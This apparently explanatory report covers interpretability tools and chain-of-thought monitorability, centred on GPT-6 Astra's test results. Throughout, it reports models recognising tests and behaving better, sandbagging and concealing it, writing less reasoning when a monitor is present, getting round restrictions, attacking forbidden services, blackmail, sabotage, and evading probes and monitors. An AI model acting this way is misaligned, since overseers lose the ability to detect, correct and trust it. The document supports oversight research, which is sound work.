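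Chang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps and can carry a plan from one problem to another. If the vectors contained the plan for solving a problem, vectors from another problem should often mislead the model, as written reasoning from another problem did. Swapping in such vectors changed the answer in only 2.5% of cases, less often than removing the vectors did. The model may need some vector in each position without depending much on its content.

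The two successful edits have a different weakness. Chang and colleagues chose their direction by its connection to the answer, so the edits show that an early thought can influence the result, but not that anyone has read the thought correctly. A better check uses the linear formula to move thoughts towards the written steps they supposedly represent, which raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points on three sets of arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a gain of 1.5 points is about 20 of 1,319 questions. Accuracy rose for every model and both training methods, which suggests that the formula captures some of the reasoning, but most of it remains unexplained.

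### Describing a vector in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbaliser that doesn't need anyone to know what its training vectors mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it in four steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and software saves one of its vectors, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. The first module, a copy of the model, receives this vector in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
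3. The second module, another copy cut off at the same layer, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
4. Software measures the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. Training adjusts the second module to reduce the distance and rewards the first for descriptions that make it small.

They report the match as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from original to rebuilt vector) / (average squared distance from original to mean vector)

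A score of 0 means the rebuilt vectors are no better than always giving the average vector, and 1 means a perfect match. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the rebuilt vectors miss 30% of the variation, and nobody knows whether that part contains anything an overseer would care about.

The match doesn't require the description to make sense to people, so the two modules could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without this initial training, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the match improved. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The match fell only slightly, so the second module was probably using the ordinary meaning of the words.

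In one case, the NLA's descriptions came close to recovering a complete method. Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result. A separate technique, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. An operator who saw only the text might have thought that the tool had returned 491.

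In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found some.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The rest of the completions were often odd, so the description captured only part of the plan.

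The descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims didn't fall during training, even though removing true claims damaged the match more than removing false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent support. They could measure errors only in claims about the input, which a person can check against the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

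Compute also limits how much an operator can read. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Each vector then takes about 500 tokens to describe. Reading every token of a million-token transcript, which is short compared with those from the Hugging Face attack, would produce about 500 million tokens of description from one layer. The researchers consider a full reading impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so the operator has to know roughly where to look.

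### Unwritten recognition of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its trace may not mention that it recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They described the vectors at 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model judge whether each description indicated recognition of a test. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if at least one description did.

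This measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. It wrote this more than 5% of the time only on a simulation that gives it a chance to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an internal rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never wrote that it was being tested. The internal rate was below 1% on real conversations that users had allowed to be used for training.

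The 50-token rule could have produced many false positives. If one description in 1,000 wrongly indicated a test, about 4.9% of transcripts would count, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. The low rate in real conversations implies fewer than about one false positive per 5,000 descriptions there, so false positives are unlikely to be a general explanation. But they may be more common on text that looks like an exam. The researchers' 5% threshold came from internal coding transcripts, where 2 of 50 counted. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and 50 transcripts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

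Nobody can check the measure against what the model "believes", so the researchers changed conditions that should raise or lower it. Steering the model's vectors towards or away from recognising a test moved the measure in the expected direction. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure stayed the same or fell, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In one rewrite, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab.

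This is good evidence that the NLA picks up something related to tests, but some of what it picks up may not be recognition of being tested. The judge also counted a description that mentioned the conventions of a well-known exam benchmark in Hausa or Yoruba, and a model could recognise that style of question without concluding anything about its own situation. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model holds a belief. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than written recognition, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. An operator can use the measure to compare evaluations, but a low value doesn't rule out recognition.

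### Which internal contents can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a related question: which of a model's internal contents could it express in words at all? To find out, they modified the logit lens. The ordinary version treats a middle-layer vector as if it were already in the form that the output layer expects. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts it first:

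logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

J-lens: softmax(W · norm(J h)), where J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Here W is the table of output weights and norm rescales the vector. The derivative measures how a small change in h would change the model's final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, so the J-lens gives the words that a vector tends to make the model say, either next or later. J has to be calculated only once for each layer, and each reading then takes little compute. The J-lens works in earlier layers than the logit lens, though its readings are still mostly noise in the first third of the model.

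Only about 25 of these words are meaningfully active at a time. They make up a part of the vector that the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the vector's variation. The researchers tested what the J-space does by swapping words in it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the J-lens showed "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

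A more demanding test used representations of the intermediate fact that the researchers had obtained without the J-lens. They split each representation into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%. The answers in these two-step inferences therefore depended mostly on the part that can be put into words.

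Other tasks hardly used the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes a broader test, in which the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

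This suggests that when a model combines facts in a new way without writing its reasoning down, an operator will often be able to read the intermediate facts as words in its internal states. If an agent finds a shortcut by combining a line in one file with a permission in another, the J-lens has a fair chance of showing something about it. A shortcut that training has made routine might never appear there, because the model could carry it out the way it continues a Spanish passage. It isn't always obvious what is routine for a model, and that could change with more practice.

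The J-lens also has built-in limits. The basic version can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, possibly because the model calculates with them outside the J-space or because its internal versions of them don't match the number words. A list such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" also doesn't show how the words relate. In a scenario about blackmail, they could belong to a plan or to a correct description of someone else's situation.

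### When nobody knows the right answer

In the Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether or not the model's answer depended on the language. A probe or other reading can therefore be correct and still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Researchers can check by changing the content and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This requires a specific alternative, such as French, and a way to recognise the expected result. Both are easy to find for a question about authors and much harder for an agent's plan that spans several hours.

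Most of the checks in these studies relied on facts the researchers already knew, such as how many legs an ant has, which runs depended on a hint, or what the planted motive was. The Russian answers are a better guide to real use because the researchers didn't know the cause beforehand and later found independent evidence for it. But a few successes don't show how often such leads are wrong.

In one audit exercise, Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the model's training data, auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the vectors. An operator who ran the audit ten times with an NLA would probably get the right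 answer at least once, but would have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

The results also depended on the layer. Text from an NLA just below the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, while text from one two-thirds of the way up mentioned only the individual habits. Someone who tried only the higher layer could have concluded that the habits had no common cause.

Nearly all the evidence on NLAs and the J-space comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, so replication would help. Anthropic has released code for both, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, works through a J-lens example on an open model. The example is a useful demonstration but much too small to test the main claims.

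The best tools have worked on large models that write text, while the studies of continuous thoughts used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. None of these studies applied an NLA or the J-lens to a large model with continuous thoughts. Both tools rely on a close connection between vectors and words, which reinforcement learning could weaken. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that training can teach a model to evade probes on its vectors, so a tool may stop working as a check if developers train against it.

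### How much of the method comes back

A probe can show that a particular influence was present if the operator already knows to look for it. The logit lens and J-lens can recover individual facts and intermediate results, and an NLA can suggest how they fit together. This was enough to reconstruct what the model had done in the rigged calculator case, but that method had only a few steps. Nobody has yet shown that these tools can recover the order of the steps in a long piece of latent reasoning and the reasons for them, as a readable trace does. They work best as a supplement to a trace, when an operator has already found a suspicious passage of a few thousand tokens.

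Prediction is harder still, but internal readings may have an advantage over text because they can show a disposition before the model acts on it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, even where the model's output looked unremarkable, the J-lens readings at the start of its response included words such as "secretly" and "fraud". Readings from the unmodified model included nothing similar. An operator who saw these words would have reason to expect trouble on later tasks, but couldn't tell from them alone what form the sabotage would take.

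Interventions can also suggest how a model would behave under other conditions. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never threatens the executive who plans to shut it down, but its J-space contains "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. This suggests that it behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The result doesn't establish how the model would act in a real office, because removing internal contents may disturb its judgement in other ways.

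The audit exercise tests more directly whether knowing a motive helps someone find the behaviour that follows from it. The NLA helped auditors identify the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Ferreira and colleagues cite Chan, Yong and Bach, who predicted misaligned outcomes more reliably from a model's vectors than from its chain of thought, but those predictions were about the outcome of reasoning already under way.

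Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether another model could infer known facts about a run from the NLA's descriptions, and it did better as the NLA trained. But they note that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on the same tests. To show that internal readings help with prediction, researchers would need to give one group of forecasters the traces and another group the traces plus the readings. Both groups would predict which methods the model will use on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers would then check the forecasts by running the model on those tasks.

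## Measuring how well the trace lets a reader see and predict behaviour

Tools for reading a model's vectors work best once an operator has found a suspicious passage, so most oversight still depends on the monitorability of the written trace. Monitorability is how much of a model's behaviour a reader can detect or predict from the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments to measure it. In each one, a model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The tester already knows the right answer to that question.

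### What the monitor has to find out

In an intervention evaluation, the tester changes one thing in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor then has to determine whether the change influenced the answer.

Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can help solve. Human experts list the possible methods, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

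In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor predicts something about the result that the tester can measure separately, such as whether the model wrote a program that cheats its tests.

Process evaluations come closest to testing whether a monitor can identify a model's method. A monitor can do well on the other evaluations without identifying much of the method, because it only has to detect one influence on the result or one feature of it.

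OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable on average. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final outputs. But some results were poor. For example, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is changing its judgement to please the user.

### Turning right and wrong flags into a score

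The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a hint changed the model's answer in 80 of 200 runs. A monitor flags 60 of those 80 and wrongly flags 12 of the other 120. Its TPR is 60/80 = 0.75, its TNR is 108/120 = 0.90, and its score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The score is named after the geometric mean of the two rates, which is √0.675, or about 0.82.

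Multiplying the rates stops a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same answer. One that never flags anything would be right in 120 of these 200 runs, but its g-mean² would be 0. Guessing scores roughly 0.25, since a monitor that flags half the runs at random gets 0.5 × 0.5.

Very different monitors can have the same score. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.75, the monitor above would still score 0.675, but it would miss 8 of the 80 real cases instead of 20. Like AUROC, the score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so most alarms may be false if the behaviour is rare.

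In intervention evaluations, even the correct verdict on whether a hint had an effect is uncertain, because a model's answers vary by chance. If it picks option B in six of ten attempts without a hint and seven of ten with it, the hint may have done nothing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter that makes the score less sensitive to such questions. OpenAI also excludes results with too few real cases, but requires only three for outcome properties. With three cases, the TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one different flag can change the score a lot.

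*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which uses the same metric, treats monitorability as a property of the model under study, whatever the monitor's abilities. OpenAI treats it as a property of both the model and the monitor, and its results support this. When different monitors read GPT-5 Thinking's work, the more capable ones generally scored higher, and monitors that were reasoning models scored higher if they could reason for longer. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same monitor.

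*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind measure that doesn't need known cases of misbehaviour. A language model rates each chain of thought for legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored high on this measure when tested on difficult benchmarks.

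Coverage does more than a flag for one influence to answer an operator's question about which method the model used. However, a plausible but false explanation can have full coverage, because a person could reach the same answer from it. For example, a model might take its answer from a hint and then write sound chemistry to justify it. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests of deliberately evasive models.

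### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

Models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint. This gave the monitor more to read, and monitoring improved, mostly for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the reasoning behind it. These results are preliminary, but the method is practical because an operator can reserve it for runs that look suspicious.

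Reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor even if nobody grades the chain of thought. A limit on length pushes a model to write less, and it might learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards. But in two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then hardly changed. Two runs are too few to settle the question, and OpenAI warned that much longer training might have a different effect.

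To study how model size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much pretraining compute for the largest as for the smallest. The larger models were both deeper and wider. OpenAI then trained all of them with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability, since a larger model can reach a given level with less written reasoning.

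It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is almost as capable and considerably easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a monitorability tax. The result makes sense because a smaller model can do less work inside each forward pass, so it has to write more of its reasoning down.

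OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller model might lose more ability on unfamiliar work than the little it lost on these tests.

### Whether a model can shape what it writes

A monitorability score describes what a model writes under the test conditions, but it doesn't show whether the model could write something less revealing. Researchers from OpenAI and universities therefore built CoT-Control, which measures controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought while still doing the task.

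The evaluation has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought, or reason only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. The instructions are harmless, but a model that can't follow them would presumably also struggle to keep incriminating information out of its reasoning.

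In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models among the 13 it tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 but repeats the 15.4% maximum. The model was about a year old by then, so OpenAI probably didn't count it as current. If so, 36.1% is the maximum for all 13 models and 15.4% is the maximum for the newer ones.

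The same models followed such instructions 38% to 69% of the time in their final outputs, so they generally understood what to do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed it had used the word and then used it four more times.

Controllability was higher in larger open models and fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low.

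*The First Few Tokens Matter*, an October 2026 study of open models with 14 to 753 billion parameters, links low controllability to a lack of variety in the first few tokens of reasoning. It finds that models can regain some control when those tokens become more varied. If so, a low score may partly reflect a pattern that later training could remove, rather than a lasting inability.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

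Six months after that reassuring result, OpenAI reported much higher controllability for GPT-6 Astra. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found a large increase in its own tests, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, though its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

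Astra's monitorability also fell when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI used the same kinds of evaluation as in 2025 and compared monitors with different access:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

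Most of the fall in the first row comes from shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol. In several environments, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

Comparing the models at equal lengths helps explain the fall, but operators choose a reasoning setting rather than a length. At the medium setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. An operator who switched from Sol to Astra and kept the same setting would therefore see a larger drop in score than that comparison suggests.

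In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One tests destructive actions, and the other tests whether a patient's stated opinion sways answers to health questions. The change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a third environment, where a coding task has no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary good practice, while Sol more often called it a bypass.

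The higher scores for actions and outputs partly reflect a real improvement. Astra's final answers were more likely than Sol's to mention the hint or opinion that had influenced them. But in one environment, Astra scored higher only because it hid a forbidden action less skilfully. OpenAI notes that Astra's intent to hide the action was no weaker.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor in these comparisons, and a model may understand its own terse notes better than another model's. Astra may therefore have scored lower partly because Sol was unfamiliar with its style. Scoring both models with an unrelated monitor would show how much this unfamiliarity affected the score. It can't explain the empty chains of thought, since they contain nothing for any monitor to read.

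### Whether architecture caused the fall

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra's reduced openness to the technique that improved its performance, reportedly recurrent depth. OpenAI found that controllability rises along with the ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. It is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training.

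Some evidence supports this view. Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, while its earlier models had shown no such trend. Reinforcement learning normally leaves a model's architecture unchanged, so architecture alone can't explain an increase during it. But a looped model might respond to the training differently from an ordinary one.

However, OpenAI's statement covers only controllability, and most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought. A model that can do more in one forward pass needs fewer written steps, whether or not it can control what it writes. To rule out architecture as a cause of the fall, OpenAI would also have to show that it didn't increase Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

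OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written training data. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. These results are consistent with the earlier statement about controllability, but architecture remains a possible cause of the shorter reasoning.

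Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual next token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can, after further training, do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements can add to this effect.

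If draganover is right, even developers who avoid looping will find their models harder to monitor as pretraining improves. But the evidence is a correlation, and newer models tend to improve in data, computation and design at the same time. A better architecture can also lower perplexity, so separating the two causes would again require comparing the same model trained with and without loops.

OpenAI expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent, though it calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A rise in controllability from 16% to 61% is therefore a reason to test evasion directly, but doesn't by itself show how much harder a model has become to monitor.

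### Better behaviour from a less readable model

The same report on Astra contains considerably better alignment results than Sol's. These are the rates of unwanted behaviour that OpenAI found:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a way round a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Retries or circumvents after an automatic reviewer blocks an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks a forbidden service planted in a very hard hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
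| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Gets a serious flag in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 tasks based on real work that OpenAI's staff had given to coding agents. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, so it may have missed more of Astra's violations if Astra's reasoning reveals less. To explain the whole difference, the monitor's catch rate for Astra's violations would have to be less than half its rate for Sol's.

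This doubt applies less to the rest of the table because those tests concern what the model did. OpenAI also built the tests in the first two rows after Astra finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. The improvement is probably real, at least under test conditions.

OpenAI argues for releasing Astra partly on the grounds that better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring. Whether it does depends on how much each changed. Suppose one model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 runs and the monitor catches 80% of these, missing 20. If its successor misbehaves in only 50 runs but the monitor catches half of them, the monitor misses 25.

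The loss of readable reasoning matters less for blatant violations. When testers told Astra to carry out forbidden actions, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly all the violations. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well, because Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

The loss matters most for behaviour that looks like an honest mistake. In one test, OpenAI had both models deliberately get questions wrong and conceal it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also saw the actions, caught almost none of either model's errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

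### Predicting behaviour on a changed input

Most of these scores concern a completed run. An operator also wants to know whether a run's trace helps predict what the model will do when something about the task changes.

Intervention evaluations measure a narrow version of this. When a monitor attributes an answer to a hint, it implicitly predicts that the model would have answered differently without the hint. But the tester chose that change beforehand and told the monitor what to look for. An operator has to choose from countless possible changes, and the score doesn't show how well the monitor would do on changes the tester didn't choose.

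A trace can fail at even this narrow task, including when the model needs written reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports results for two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions with hints. In some of the cases where the monitor missed a hint's influence, the model gave the hinted answer only when it wrote out its reasoning. The writing evidently played a part in the choice, so the usual explanation for missed hints, that the model settles on the answer internally and then invents reasons for it, doesn't seem to fit these cases.

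A small change in instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely there, Astra's reasoning always mentioned the limits of the exercise, but Astra often broke them anyway. A reader who took these mentions as a sign of restraint would have predicted badly. Knowing how Astra interpreted the limits was more useful. OpenAI reviewed reasoning from coding work and found that misbehaviour often came from treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. Someone who knew this could have guessed that a clear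 rule would help, though probably not that it would cut the rate thirtyfold.

The institute can't say how far these figures apply outside a simulation, because Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and the traces don't establish whether this affected its actions.

Developers can also try to make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The measure is mutual information:

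I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the question, C the chain of thought and Y the output. H is the remaining uncertainty about the output, so the formula measures how much the chain of thought reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. If the question alone leaves two equally likely outputs and the chain of thought settles which one follows, the chain of thought carries one bit of information.

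The method restored some monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it. In models that had not lost monitorability, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. This gain was in predicting the model's next output, not its behaviour on another task.

The reward also has a theoretical weakness, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. A chain of thought written in a perfect cipher carries as much information about the output as the original. Bakker and Anwar avoid training the model against a monitor, which could teach it to evade that monitor, but a developer using their method would still need to check separately that the reasoning is legible.

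To measure how much a trace helps readers predict a model's response to a changed input, researchers need to compare predictions made with and without the trace. Suppose readers who see only the original question and answer predict the model's response to the changed question correctly 80% of the time, and readers who also see the trace do so 84% of the time. The trace then adds four percentage points. Reporting only the 84% would overstate how much the trace helps, because readers could have made most of those predictions without it.

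Running the model on realistic tasks may predict its behaviour better than reading old traces. OpenAI simulated coding work this way by replaying earlier conversations and having each model continue from the same point. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This method measures how often the model misbehaves on the kinds of task in the sample. Reading traces can then help explain the failures and identify other conditions to test.

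### Concealment with and without instructions

Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to. Such tests measure ability, and a model that can hide its reasoning when told to may never do so unprompted. OpenAI stresses this point when it presents these findings alongside Astra's better alignment results.

A partial exception comes from a test in which testers had Astra attack a planted service. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra had information that such a monitor was present, it wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful runs contained no reasoning. Nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, so the concealment was spontaneous. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

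In a test of deliberate wrong answers, however, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference. The tendency seems to depend on the situation, so an operator can't assume that a score from one setting will hold in another.

A model could also distort the monitorability score. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its cheats, but Astra didn't become more monitorable when asked to. So a model might find it hard to look more transparent than it is, at least on this test. It could still be open about its reasoning during testing and write less of it elsewhere.

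### When the model recognises the test

Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed such signs. This is only a partial check, because a model that writes less can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo Research found higher rates of test awareness in its own tests of strategic deception. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of runs. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

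Monitorability is also harder to measure in better-behaved models, because a model that hardly ever cheats gives testers few real cases for the monitor to find. Testers can use evaluations that don't involve misbehaviour, such as asking which theorem the model used, but OpenAI doesn't know how well those results predict whether a monitor will catch a real failure. They can also tell the model to misbehave, but instructed concealment differs from spontaneous concealment.

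### Developers grading their own models

OpenAI designed the suite, trained the models, chose the monitor and interpreted the results. In one environment where Astra did worse, OpenAI attributed most of the gap in short chains of thought to the monitor's threshold for classing behaviour as suspicious. It also dismissed some apparent improvements after reading the transcripts. These judgements may be right, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check them. However, OpenAI published results that reflect badly on its flagship, which makes the overall finding of a decline more credible.

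Guan and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets and the metric's code in April 2026, so outsiders can test any model whose full chain of thought they can see. They usually can't see it for closed models. Apollo had access to Astra's visible reasoning for two days and compared it with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's controllability and its ability to work without writing out its reasoning, but didn't complete its tests on agent tasks and made no claim about overall monitorability.

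The institute had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning to monitor its own hacking tests. On long simulated runs, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. An outside operator with the same access would have had to judge much of Astra's work from its actions, however well the full chain of thought had scored inside OpenAI.

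## Deciding what to disclose and which architectures to avoid

A developer planning its next model may have to choose between a design that keeps long reasoning in text and one that is cheaper or more capable but puts less of its reasoning in text. Looped transformers and continuous thoughts both present this choice.

### Who bears the cost

A developer that keeps the more readable design pays for the extra computing that longer written reasoning takes. Inc. Russia points out that this expense adds up for a company handling millions of requests. Customers also wait longer for answers, and some may move to a rival that chose the less readable design.

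A developer that picks the cheaper design keeps most of the savings, but other people bear much of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI built the agents that attacked it. The choice can also make attacks harder to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated this one, said in a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined his investigation.

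Suppose that each year the less readable design saves its developer $100 million but adds $150 million to the expected damage from incidents that nobody catches in time. If only $30 million of that damage falls on the developer, the developer gains $70 million a year while society as a whole loses $50 million. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues on similar grounds that developers will by default give up too much readable reasoning.

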